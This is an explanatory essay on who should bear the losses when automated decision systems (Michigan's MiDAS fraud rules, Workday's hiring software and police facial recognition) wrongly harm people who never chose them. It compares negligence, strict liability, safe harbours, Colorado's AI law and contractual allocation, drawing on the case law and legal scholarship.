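# Who should pay when AI decisions harm people who never chose the system

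## The people affected and the ways a loss can be allocated

Government agencies, employers and police forces use software to help decide who has cheated on a benefit claim, who gets a job interview and whom to arrest. Some of this software is artificial intelligence in the current sense, trained on data, and some follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. Both kinds make mistakes, and people can lose money, work or liberty as a result. Tort law, under which a court can order compensation for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, is one way to decide who bears the loss. Anti-discrimination statutes and constitutional claims against officials can also decide this in some cases.

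Four parties usually have a role. The developer builds or trains the system or the model inside it. The vendor, often the same company, supplies the system to the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The affected person is someone those decisions are about, who neither bought nor operates the system.

Patti Jo Cahoo drew unemployment benefits in Michigan in the first half of 2013. Two years later, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency found her guilty of fraud because she had not answered an online questionnaire. It charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. Reviewers later overturned every fraud finding that rested on a missed questionnaire. The agency had used a system called MiDAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, FAST Enterprises designed the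 platform and CSG Government Solutions recommended the automation. FAST was the developer and vendor, the agency was the deployer, and Cahoo was the affected person.

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a maker of personnel software, for discrimination. According to his complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later. He applied through a platform that Workday supplies to employers by subscription, which makes Workday both developer and vendor, and the employers the deployers. A June 2026 decision also concerned whether the case could continue and was not a final ruling on the merits, according to lawyers at the firm Duane Morris.

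In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed and held him for 30 hours. The New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) traced the false facial recognition match that led to the arrest. NEC and Rank One Computing had developed the face-matching components. DataWorks Plus built them into a product and supplied it to the state for $5.5 million. An examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's camera with 49 million photographs, found Williams's driving licence picture among the results and sent it to Detroit police as a lead. The case therefore involved two developers, a vendor and two public bodies that shared the deployer's work.

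In the Williams case, NEC and Rank One had contracts with DataWorks Plus, which had a contract with the state. The match then passed between police forces, and Williams had no agreement with any of these parties. The chain was shorter in Cahoo's and Mobley's cases, where the main contract was between the vendor and the deployer, but the affected person was again not a party to it. The businesses and agencies in each chain can agree among themselves who is responsible for what. The state police's report on Williams carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification, and NEC's spokesman later made the same point about matches in general. Such warnings may help a supplier in a dispute with its customer, but they did not help Williams.

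In some cases, even more organizations stand between the developer and the person harmed. In Florida, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Idemia supplied the algorithms for a system run by the Pinellas County sheriff. The Jacksonville sheriff's office searched with it, and the Jacksonville Beach police then arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The police in Fargo, North Dakota, had no face-recognition software of their own. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that the match that led them to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee, came from the police in neighbouring West Fargo.

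Anyone in this position has to work out which of the parties involved to sue. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union and its co-counsel filed for Dillon, names a city, a sheriff and two officers as defendants, but no company. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky suit against a detective.

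### What "never chose" means

None of these people chose the system that misjudged them, but some had less choice than others. Williams comes closest to a pure bystander. He had no dealings with the police over the watches, and his driving licence linked him to the software. Florida's database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including licence photographs. To stay out of such a database, a person would at least have to give up the right to drive.

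Michigan has one unemployment agency, so anyone out of work who wants the benefit has to apply there, as Cahoo did. The agency let her choose between email and paper, but not how it would check for fraud. This weakens the argument that she accepted its procedures by applying.

Mobley formally had the most freedom, since nobody obliged him to apply to Unum and a rejected applicant can try the next employer. He complains that the next employer also used Workday, and that he was rejected this way more than 100 times. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts only applications to Workday's customers and doesn't show how many other employers he could have tried. Still, the customers had some control that he lacked. Some of them can turn Workday's AI features on or off, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a summary of a later order in the case. Applicants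 can't change that setting and have no obvious way to find out what the employer chose.

Being able to choose a seller gives customers some protection. The economist Steven Shavell illustrates this with restaurants in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Diners who know how likely each restaurant is to poison them weigh that risk along with the price of the meal, so a dirty restaurant loses customers to a clean one even if no court ever makes it pay damages. Diners who know they cannot judge the risk might insist on a guarantee. Shavell concludes that if customers had perfect knowledge, the liability rule would not matter, because the market would already produce the right amount of care. Strangers have no market relationship with the seller, so they have none of these protections.

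A benefits agency buying a fraud-detection tool can test it first, refuse it, ask for a lower price, or demand that the vendor cover any losses. The people claiming benefits can do none of these things. They also cannot count on the agency to bargain for them, because an agency that does not pay for false accusations saves money by buying a cheap tool, even if the tool makes many of them.

The contrast between customers and third parties is one of degree. Customers often misjudge risks, and then the market fails to protect them too. People wronged by a public agency are often voters, which gives them some say over what the agency buys. But voting is a slow remedy, and a poor one for a small group that other voters may suspect of fraud.

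### Where the loss can fall

Once a loss has happened, someone has to bear it. If the law does nothing, that is the person who suffered it, so leaving things alone is an allocation like any other. The main possibilities are these:

- The victim keeps the loss. This happens when the law gives no right to sue or shields the defendant, and also when a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover.
- Whoever was careless pays. If everyone took reasonable care, the victim keeps the loss.
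- The deployer or the developer pays, however careful it was.
- Several of the parties share the loss.
- The public pays, through taxes or a compensation fund.

In practice, these ways of allocating a loss can overlap. Michigan eventually agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people whom MiDAS had falsely accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). When announcing the settlement, the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the suit was about the wrongful seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets. The deployer formally paid, but because it was a state agency, the money was public, and any claimant who pays tax in Michigan helped to fund the compensation. If the deployer were a private employer, payment by the deployer and payment by the public would be quite different outcomes.

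To illustrate the legal rules behind the list, suppose a false face match costs a man $10,000 in lost wages and lawyers' fees.

Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. If the police checked the match as thoroughly as a careful force would and still arrested the wrong man, he recovers nothing from them. To win, he has to show what they should have done differently.

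Under strict liability, the man has to show that the defendant's activity, or a defect in its product, caused his loss, and the defendant then owes him the $10,000 even if it took every sensible precaution. American courts use the rule sparingly. According to Shavell (2018), they apply it to an activity only if the activity is uncommon and poses a highly significant danger even with reasonable care.

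Joint and several liability covers cases in which more than one party is responsible. If a court puts 60 percent of the blame on the police and 40 percent on the vendor, the man may collect the whole $10,000 from either, and whichever pays can usually try to recover the other's share. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the police bear the $4,000 loss that the man would bear without the rule.

An indemnity clause is a contract term in which one party agrees to cover another's liability. If the police had promised to indemnify the vendor, they would pay the vendor's $4,000 as well as their own $6,000. The man did not sign that contract, and it generally does not limit how much he can claim or from whom. But it can greatly weaken the vendor's incentive to spend money on avoiding liability, because the vendor expects its customer to pay.

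People judge these arrangements by three aims: compensation, prevention and fairness. Compensation means returning the victim, as far as money can, to where he would have been without the error. Dillon had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out of jail, and his mugshot stayed online after prosecutors dropped the charges. Money can repay the loan, but it can do much less about the mugshot. Compensation also needs a defendant who is able to pay, and one old argument for making manufacturers pay is that they can spread a loss by insuring against it or by raising the price a little for every buyer. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey lists this among the reasons courts gave for strict liability.

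A party that expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them, up to the point where a further precaution costs more than the harm it averts. If a $500 check on each match prevents $2,000 of harm on average, a police force will make the check if it bears that harm, but may not if it bears none of it. By the same reasoning, a $500 check that prevents only $50 of harm is not worth making, though the people who suffer the remaining errors may disagree, particularly if nobody compensates them.

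One argument about fairness is that the people harmed impose no comparable risk in return. Two motorists expose each other to much the same danger, but a benefit claimant endangers nobody at the agency or the software company, so it seems wrong that she should bear the loss from a system that others run for their own purposes. A firm that tested its product properly can reply that it did nothing to deserve having to pay. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies of how people assign responsibility for accidents between strangers. A substantial share, depending on the situation, would hold a party liable even if it had not been negligent. That counts against the idea that blame is the only fair ground for making someone pay, but it does not show that most people would impose liability without negligence for a wrong decision about a job or a benefit.

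The aims of compensating victims and preventing errors often conflict. A public fund could pay victims quickly but give an agency no reason to check its matches, unless the agency had to reimburse the fund. A negligence rule might lead the agency to make exactly the right checks but leave victims of the remaining errors without compensation.

### Rule-based software

Several of the cases cited in arguments about AI liability, including Michigan's, do not involve machine learning. MiDAS used chains of if-then rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan calls "logic trees". If a claimant did not return the questionnaire within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the rules produced a finding of deliberate fraud. They did the same if a claimant ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if she also denied intentionally giving false information. Agency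 staff could use the same trees to decide cases. The agency estimated that full automation might account for only about 14.8 percent of the fraud findings it later reviewed.

Whether the harm came from a bad rule or a badly trained model makes little difference to who should pay. A claimant who loses her tax refund is in the same position either way. She has no contract with whoever built the system, she could not have refused it, and the same parties could bear the loss. The court in Mobley's case reasoned similarly about discrimination law. It found nothing in the statutes or the case law that distinguishes giving a function to software from giving it to a person, and looked to the function itself.

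The kind of software does matter for proof and for dividing responsibility between vendor and deployer. Someone who obtains a logic tree can read it and point to the faulty branch, while a face-matching algorithm returns a similarity score that even its operators may be unable to explain. On responsibility, the court that let the claim against Workday go ahead relied on the allegation that the software took part in the decision and was not "simply implementing in a rote way" employers' criteria. A vendor whose program only carries out its customer's written rules would have a better argument that the customer alone should be responsible for them.

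## The view that only careless parties should pay

Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents in American law, and the people who would keep it for AI think liability should depend on blame. They argue that a company or caseworker who acted as a sensible person would has not wronged anybody, even if somebody was hurt, and that making them pay anyway treats them like a competitor who tested nothing.

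The trade group TechNet (2026) took this position in testimony against a Rhode Island bill that would make AI developers liable for injuries however careful they had been. It argued that strict liability should apply to inherently dangerous activities, not to a general-purpose technology used in nearly every industry. It asked that developers have a defence if they took reasonable care, kept up with the state of the art or followed recognised safety frameworks.

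The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) had opposed a similar bill a year earlier because developers see little of what their customers do with a model. It wanted each party to be responsible for the step it controls, and added that deployers are often best placed to understand and monitor the risks of a particular use.

Negligence law can already divide fault among several parties. MacKenzie (2025), in *AI Tort Liability*, gives the example of a developer who fails to warn, a deployer who fails to supervise and a user who relies unreasonably on the output, each of whom can bear a share. MacKenzie, a retired judge, thinks AI presents new facts but not a new legal category. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion about tort law as a whole, including product liability. He thinks AI calls for targeted refinements, mainly for very complex systems and for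 those whose benefits go largely to people other than their operators.

Supporters also worry that strict liability for AI would discourage the use of systems that make fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose that staff wrongly accuse 40 of every 10,000 benefit claimants, and a new system would wrongly accuse 20. If the agency had to pay for all of the system's errors but only for careless errors by staff, it might keep the worse method because it was cheaper. A negligence rule would treat both methods alike, but so would a law that made the agency pay for every false accusation, whether staff or the system made it. The argument is therefore stronger against strict liability for AI alone than against strict liability in general.

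TechNet's claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety is weaker. A developer that pays for every injury saves money each time it prevents one. It can no longer escape liability altogether by being careful, but that is a much smaller change than TechNet suggests.

### A caseworker accepts a false flag

Suppose a system flags a claimant for hiding a month's wages that actually belonged to someone with a similar name. A caseworker accepts the flag without checking it, and the agency demands $3,000 back. To win a negligence case, the claimant has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. According to Lawfare, scholars usually divide such a case into four or five elements. The four-part version is duty, breach, cause and damage.

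She first has to show that the caseworker or the agency owed her a duty of care. Drivers owe one to anyone they might hit, but duties to prevent financial loss are narrower, and a public agency may be immune from suit. Her claim could fail at this stage, before the court considers the software. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. Confusing two similar names probably wouldn't qualify.

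Breach means falling short of reasonable care. If the agency told staff to compare Social Security numbers and the caseworker skipped that step, breach is easy to show. If she followed her instructions, the claimant can look at the agency's own conduct. According to MacKenzie, a deployer can be careless by choosing a system unfit for the task, failing to train staff in its limits, or relying on it for serious decisions despite known accuracy problems.

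The breach must then have caused the loss. If the state's wage file was wrong, a proper check might have turned up the same false record, in which case skipping the check made no difference. The harm must also be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless, as it plainly is when someone loses benefits after an unchecked accusation. MacKenzie argues that nobody has to explain the model's inner workings to prove any of this, because the court is looking for a human failure. That is right about a skipped check, but it helps less if the claimant blames the developer for training the model badly, since she would then need evidence that a better model would not have flagged her.

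The last requirement is damage, a loss that the law will compensate. The $3,000 is easy to count, but courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

### How much care is enough

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Call the burden of a precaution B, the probability of harm without it P, and the size of the loss L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

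B < P × L

Suppose a call to the employer takes $15 of staff time. If 5 percent of flags are false and each false flag costs a claimant $3,000, the expected loss is $150 per flag, so the caseworker should call. Even if the call would expose only half of the false flags, it would save $75 on average, more than it costs. But if only one flag in a thousand is false, the expected loss is $3, and she can reasonably skip the call. Michigan billed Patti Jo Cahoo $35,475 in all. For a loss that size, a $15 check is worth making even if only about one check in 2,400 stops a false finding.

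The test is harder to apply to a system that is more accurate than staff on average. Using it may well be the careful choice, but the system will still accuse some honest people. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes treating an algorithm as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work.

In the example above, staff make 40 false accusations per 10,000 claims and AI systems make 20. If each handles half of the claims, the combined rate is 30, so a product with a rate of 25 passes. Once AI handles 90 percent of the claims, the combined rate falls to 22 and the same product fails. The standard tightens as the technology improves, and it gives companies a reason to release only systems that make people safer overall. However, the 25 people whom a passing product wrongly accuses receive no compensation.

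### Errors that users cannot see

The law professor Andrew Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that this gap could undermine much of negligence law. He distinguishes systems that copy a human ability from systems that look for patterns people can't find. People can tell when a car's vision software mistakes a bus for a crosswalk. But a system that recommends treatment for a particular patient is useful because it detects what doctors miss, so a doctor who disagrees with it has no principled way to tell whether the recommendation is wrong.

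For the second kind of system, reasonable care depends on whether the decision to use it was reasonable. Selbst argues that if it was, the user cannot be unreasonable for missing errors that no human could detect. A court could still make the user pay, but that would in effect be strict liability. If it did not, the victim would get nothing. Under Hand's formula, a check that cannot reveal the error does not lower the probability of harm, so leaving it out is not negligent, however large the loss. AI might reduce total injuries while the people still injured lose the claim they would have had against a careless human.

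Building systems that people can interpret solves part of the problem. Selbst describes a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the hospital's data was real, probably because asthmatics noticed breathing trouble early and got emergency treatment. Since the model was interpretable, doctors could see the link and recognise that it made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, they would not have known whether to believe it.

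Human attention is another limit, since doctors start to ignore alerts when their software raises too many. If courts expected exceptional vigilance, fewer people would use the software, but if they accepted what an average doctor manages, more patients would go without compensation.

This objection matters more for some decisions by agencies, employers and police than for others. Selbst's main examples come from medicine, finance, data security and driving, and he puts employment and policing largely outside tort law. A fraud flag usually concerns a past fact that an agency can check with a payslip or a phone call. Anyone who read Michigan's rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud could have seen that it was a mistake. People can match faces too, so an officer can at least compare the two pictures. The objection is strongest for predictions, such as who will do well in a job, because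 the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition wants responsibility to follow control and expects deployers to manage the risks of use. This industry position runs into difficulty if the deployer's staff cannot see the errors and the developer cannot see how the staff use the system, because each party may then be able to show that it took reasonable care.

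### Testing, audits and safe harbours

One reply is to look for carelessness earlier, among the people who chose and tested the system. An agency can estimate how many flags are false even if it cannot tell which ones. For example, it could have investigators check 200 flagged claims. If 30 of those claimants were honest, 15 percent of the flags would be false, and if each false flag led to a $3,000 loss, the expected loss would be $450 per flag. Treating flags as proof would then be careless, even if no caseworker could have identified the false ones.

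Selbst sets aside the decision to adopt a system, because someone has already made that decision by the time a user has to act on the output. That is fair to a doctor whose hospital bought the software, but an agency that bought its own software can be held responsible for the purchase. Even a system that passes an honest test will produce some false accusations, and the people accused will have no careless party to sue. Advocates of strict liability add that, under a negligence rule, a careful agency can run the system as often as it likes.

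*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues that developers whose autonomous systems cause personal injury should not escape liability on the ground that the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. Selbst would agree in part, since he thinks the kinds of harm that a single-purpose tool can do are foreseeable, but he argues that a user can know that some errors will happen without knowing how to prevent any one of them. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, California has barred businesses since January 2026 from using a related defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That differs from a caseworker's defence that she wasn't careless because she had no means of spotting the error.

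Audits might gradually show what careful use looks like. Selbst writes that companies keep their error records secret and that systems trained on local data may fail differently in different places, so courts have little to learn from. He suggests a public collection of known failures, with tax incentives or legal protection for companies that contribute. A study he cites gives some reason for hope, as it found that staff in Duke's hospital system developed new intuitions about a sepsis-detection tool after working with it for a while. California has also passed a law, SB 813, which Senator McNerney's office says sets up voluntary assessments of AI systems by independent organisations, though the companies with the most to hide may not take part.

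Legislatures can go further and create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes one in which companies or a standards body would agree on best practices. Companies that followed these practices would be effectively safe from lawsuits, while a start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance.

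A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional objected that defendants can already offer compliance with industry standards as evidence of care. Juries may decide that compliance was not enough, and the reader thought they should keep that power because the companies writing the standards have a financial interest in them. The objection is especially strong for affected persons, who do not help write the standards and, under a safe harbour, could not argue that those standards were too low. A presumption of reasonable care that the other side can rebut would be milder than a safe harbour.

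### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It presumed that those who met its requirements had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

The presumption never took effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the earlier act "never implemented." A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, and the governor signed a replacement in May (Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The vendor GLACIS lists the presumption among the other provisions removed. As of November 20, the replacement was due to take effect on January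 1, 2027.

People affected get procedural rights instead. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, lists a right to correct wrong data and a right to request meaningful human review of an adverse decision. The law covers employment and public benefits among other fields, but its list does not mention policing. It creates no new private right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. In October the attorney general's department said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that this promise is not binding. If the department keeps it, ordinary carelessness will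 be a low priority.

People can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws. In those cases, the new act divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes that a developer is not liable for uses it did not intend. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using governance standards to show reasonable care, even without the presumption.

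Neither version would do much to compensate someone in Cahoo's position. The old duty concerned discrimination, and a false fraud finding can ruin a claimant without discrimination. The right to human review might have helped her more if the reviewer had looked at her records as well as the system's output.

### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Ball would rather have contracts settle most questions of who pays. He thinks businesses that deal with each other can divide foreseeable losses better than courts can. In his sketch, AI systems would negotiate each customer's terms using estimates of the risk, so an AI company might cover more of a florist's losses than a hospital's. The contract could also include an estimate of the chance of harm to outsiders and provide for compensating them. In exchange, AI companies would get protection from tort claims. Ball excludes catastrophes from the scheme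 and would let lawmakers set minimum terms.

The reader who objected to the safe harbour first made the more basic point that an injured outsider has no contract with the developer and no obligation to make one. The contract terms an outsider would accept depend on what she could claim without a contract. If she is refused a claim against a careless developer, she bears the loss even though she could do least to prevent it.

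Ball answered that AI safety advocates "myopically obsess" over third-party harm, while businesses and their insurers are trying to work out who pays for everyday failures. He suspects that contracts cannot handle some harms to outsiders, but that these are relatively rare. He accepts that contracts and tort law can work side by side, but doubts that the threat of negligence suits makes companies more careful and does not want juries deciding highly technical questions.

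His suspicion that such cases are rare does not hold for systems that make decisions about people, though it may hold for a business whose AI model botches its own accounts. Benefit claimants, job applicants and suspects are always outside the contract, and Michigan's settlement alone covered about 3,000 such people. The law professor Charlotte Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability already distance AI makers from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover anything.

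A vendor shielded from claimants' lawsuits would have little reason to pay for Ball's clause compensating outsiders, and an agency that doesn't bear the losses from false accusations would have little reason to ask for it. A legislature could require the clause as a minimum term, but it would then have to decide whom to compensate, for which losses and at whose expense, much as it would in writing a liability law.

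## The view that the deployer should pay even when careful

Under a negligence rule, a person harmed by an AI system gets nothing if everyone involved took reasonable care. Supporters of strict liability for deployers would make the agency, employer or police force pay anyway, because it chose to run the system and runs it for its own purposes. Most US states already apply this rule to demolition firms, which must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if the crew laid the dynamite carefully.

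As it stands, the courts' doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities would rarely help a person falsely accused of fraud by an agency or rejected by an employer's software. The moral and economic reasons behind the doctrine apply to those decisions better than the doctrine itself does, though they have gaps too.

### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Disused mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish lay beneath it, and the water broke through them and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had not known the ground was weak, but the Lords made them pay. Lord Cairns said they had put their land to a "non-natural use" and had done so at their own peril. Lord Cranworth added that a person who collects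 something dangerous on his land is responsible if it escapes, "however careful he may have been".

The judges thought this fair because the mine owner had done nothing wrong and would have lost nothing if the mill owners had not brought the water there. An honest benefit claimant could say the same about an agency's fraud-detection system.

American courts came to apply a similar rule to blasting. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel for New York City had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage. The garage's owner and a man whose car was inside sued for the damage without trying to prove carelessness. Since 1893 New York had required such proof unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the property, because its judges feared that a stricter rule would hold back the building of towns. The state's highest court dropped the requirement.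 It pointed out that nobody was asking to stop the blasting, and it thought the blaster should bear the cost rather than an innocent neighbour. An agency that had to pay for false accusations could likewise go on using its software.

Most American courts now work from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, a collection for law students, has the text of the two recent versions. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) lists six factors for a court to weigh:

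- how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being common
- whether it is out of place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, illustrated these factors with a case from 1822. A balloonist came down in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that ran to rescue him trampled the vegetables. He had not been careless, since nobody could land a balloon on an exact spot, but he still had to pay for the vegetables. He could have hit the crowd, few people flew balloons, emptier land lay nearby, and the pastime was worth little to the city.

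Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

### Why the tests rarely cover decisions about people

The requirement of physical harm excludes most of these cases. Patti Jo Cahoo lost money to Michigan's unemployment agency, and Derek Mobley says he lost job opportunities. Robert Williams lost his liberty for 30 hours in custody, which is not a bodily injury. Someone the police hurt during a mistaken arrest would have a physical injury. But the Restatement (Second) limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and a broken wrist is more obviously a risk of arresting people than of using facial recognition.

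Common usage is another obstacle to strict liability. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is common if a large fraction of the community takes part in it. Shavell (2018) writes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that even a single company's activity may count as common if it is pervasive, as a gas company's pipelines are. By that reasoning, a state agency that screens every unemployment claim is doing something common, and so is a police force that searches the faces of millions of licensed drivers. Strict liability for hiring software would face the same obstacle, since Mobley counts more than 100 rejections through Workday's platform alone.

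It is hard to see why strict liability should be limited to uncommon activities. Shavell argues that if one person's activity is dangerous enough to her neighbours to justify strict liability, the case for it is just as good when many other people do the same thing, and the total harm is then larger. He traces the limit to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938 and finds nothing like it in other countries. In 1930, a French court held a department store liable after its delivery truck struck a girl, although nobody could show that the driver had been negligent. The French rule concerns physical things, however, so someone wronged by software would need a further argument there too.

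American courts still apply the requirement. In 2012 a ram in Washington state knocked down an 82-year-old farmer named Jay Rhodes and butted him for up to half an hour, breaking five ribs, his sternum and his shoulder. Rhodes argued for strict liability because everybody knows that rams are dangerous. An appeals court refused, partly because keeping rams is a normal and useful part of farming.

A claimant who got past these two obstacles would still have to show that care could not have removed the risk. Posner wrote the leading opinion on this point in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), which Open Casebook reprints. A tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, had leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The yard's operator spent $981,022.75 on decontamination and sued Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. The trial judge held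 Cyanamid strictly liable, but the appeals court reversed.

Posner argues that if people can avoid an accident by being careful, the threat of a negligence suit is enough, and courts have "no need to switch to strict liability." The tank car had leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly. He reserves strict liability for accidents that care cannot prevent but that a company could avoid by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it.

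On this view, Michigan's false fraud findings and Williams's arrest look like negligence cases, because a simple check would have exposed the errors. An employer has no such check on its predictions about job applicants, so it could avoid errors only by using the software for fewer jobs or not at all. A case like Mobley's therefore best fits Posner's reasons for strict liability, but a rejected applicant is the least likely to have suffered physical harm.

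Posner also made a point that supports strict liability. When chemical companies warned the court that it would devastate their industry, he replied that if care prevents nearly all spills, strict liability adds only slightly to what careful companies pay. Likewise, if a police force is right that careful officers would catch almost every false match, strict liability would add only slightly to what it pays.

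His opinion also explains why this doctrine focuses on deployers. He wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, and the activity in the case was moving acrylonitrile by rail, not making it. A company that writes face-matching software is in roughly Cyanamid's position, while a police force that arrests people based on a match is closer to the railway.

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that some AI systems could pass the six-factor test as it stands. Henson's main example is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that costly patients were the neediest. Black patients had historically spent less, partly because they had less access to care, so the software was less likely to pick them even when they were sicker than white patients.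 The doctors had no access to the training data and could not have noticed the pattern. Henson concludes that reasonable care could not have removed the risk. Henson would drop the test's factors about common usage and place. The proposal covers only injuries to people, land or property, but a patient who misses out on treatment may well have such an injury.

It is hard to decide whose care counts. The doctors could not see the bias, but outside researchers found it in 2019 by comparing the predictions with patients' health, and the developer could perhaps have made the same comparison. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous only if the risk remains even when all actors take reasonable care. If the developer could have fixed the software with ordinary testing, the hospital's use of it would not be abnormally dangerous, and a careful hospital would owe nothing.

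Another existing doctrine might avoid the requirement of physical harm. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would similarly treat an AI system as an agent and hold responsible whoever is best able to monitor and direct it. Early in a system's life that is often the developer, but Lior expects it to be the operator more often as use spreads. Parties that share control would be jointly and severally liable.

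The comparison with employees is imperfect, though, because an employer pays for an employee's accident only if the employee did something wrong, such as driving carelessly. An unavoidable software error is not carelessness in any ordinary sense. Courts would therefore have to either make the agency pay for every error, which is in effect strict liability, or create a standard of reasonable behaviour for software.

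### Risks that run in one direction

In 1972 the law professor George Fletcher proposed a moral basis for strict liability. In Shavell's summary, Fletcher considered it appropriate only for one-sided risks, not reciprocal ones. On this view, a pilot who crashes into a house should pay even if he flew well, because the people inside never endangered him.

An honest benefit claimant ruined by a mistaken fraud check is in much the same position as the people in the house. Some claimants cheat the agency, but she is not one of them. The agency could reply that she benefits from fraud checks, because taxpayers might not support the scheme without them. But other honest claimants get that benefit without being ruined. If the scheme compensated her from its own budget, everyone who gains from the checks would share the cost of their mistakes.

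Fletcher's idea also does not support the common-usage requirement when one group bears all the risk. Driving is common, but pedestrians pose little danger to drivers. Even if every public office in the country used screening software, benefit claimants would not be imposing the same risk on anyone.

The trouble is that the argument is not specific to AI. A detective who misreads a fingerprint or a caseworker who misreads a payslip also imposes a one-sided risk. Anyone who accepts Fletcher's principle for software should accept it for these human decisions too, which would change the law greatly. Supporters may welcome that change, but they need to defend it for all such decisions.

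### Handing the decision to a machine

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, makes an argument that does depend on the use of a machine. In her account, tort law enforces a duty that people in a community owe each other to notice those around them, understand their situation and change course in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who does this badly is negligent. Tilley also considers it wrong to hand the whole task to something that cannot do it, even if doing so was sensible and the danger small, because the person has given up the chance to take care at all.

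She thinks this explains the old cases better than the usual explanation, extraordinary danger. Once somebody sets off dynamite, they cannot stop the blast for a passer-by. In 1948 California's highest court applied strict liability to a pest-control business using cyanide gas, which would leak however carefully the exterminator tried to confine it. When cars first appeared, some people called them "devil-wagons" and wanted them treated like dynamite, but judges refused because a driver stayed in control.

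Tilley would apply strict liability to AI that replaces a person's judgment and negligence to AI that assists it. *Just Strict Liability* discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Tilley would hold Uber strictly liable. She would also hold Knickerbocker Village, a New York housing complex where face recognition controlled the doors, strictly liable if the system locked out residents or let in intruders who did harm. But she puts the arrest of Williams under negligence, because officers received the match and decided for themselves what to do.

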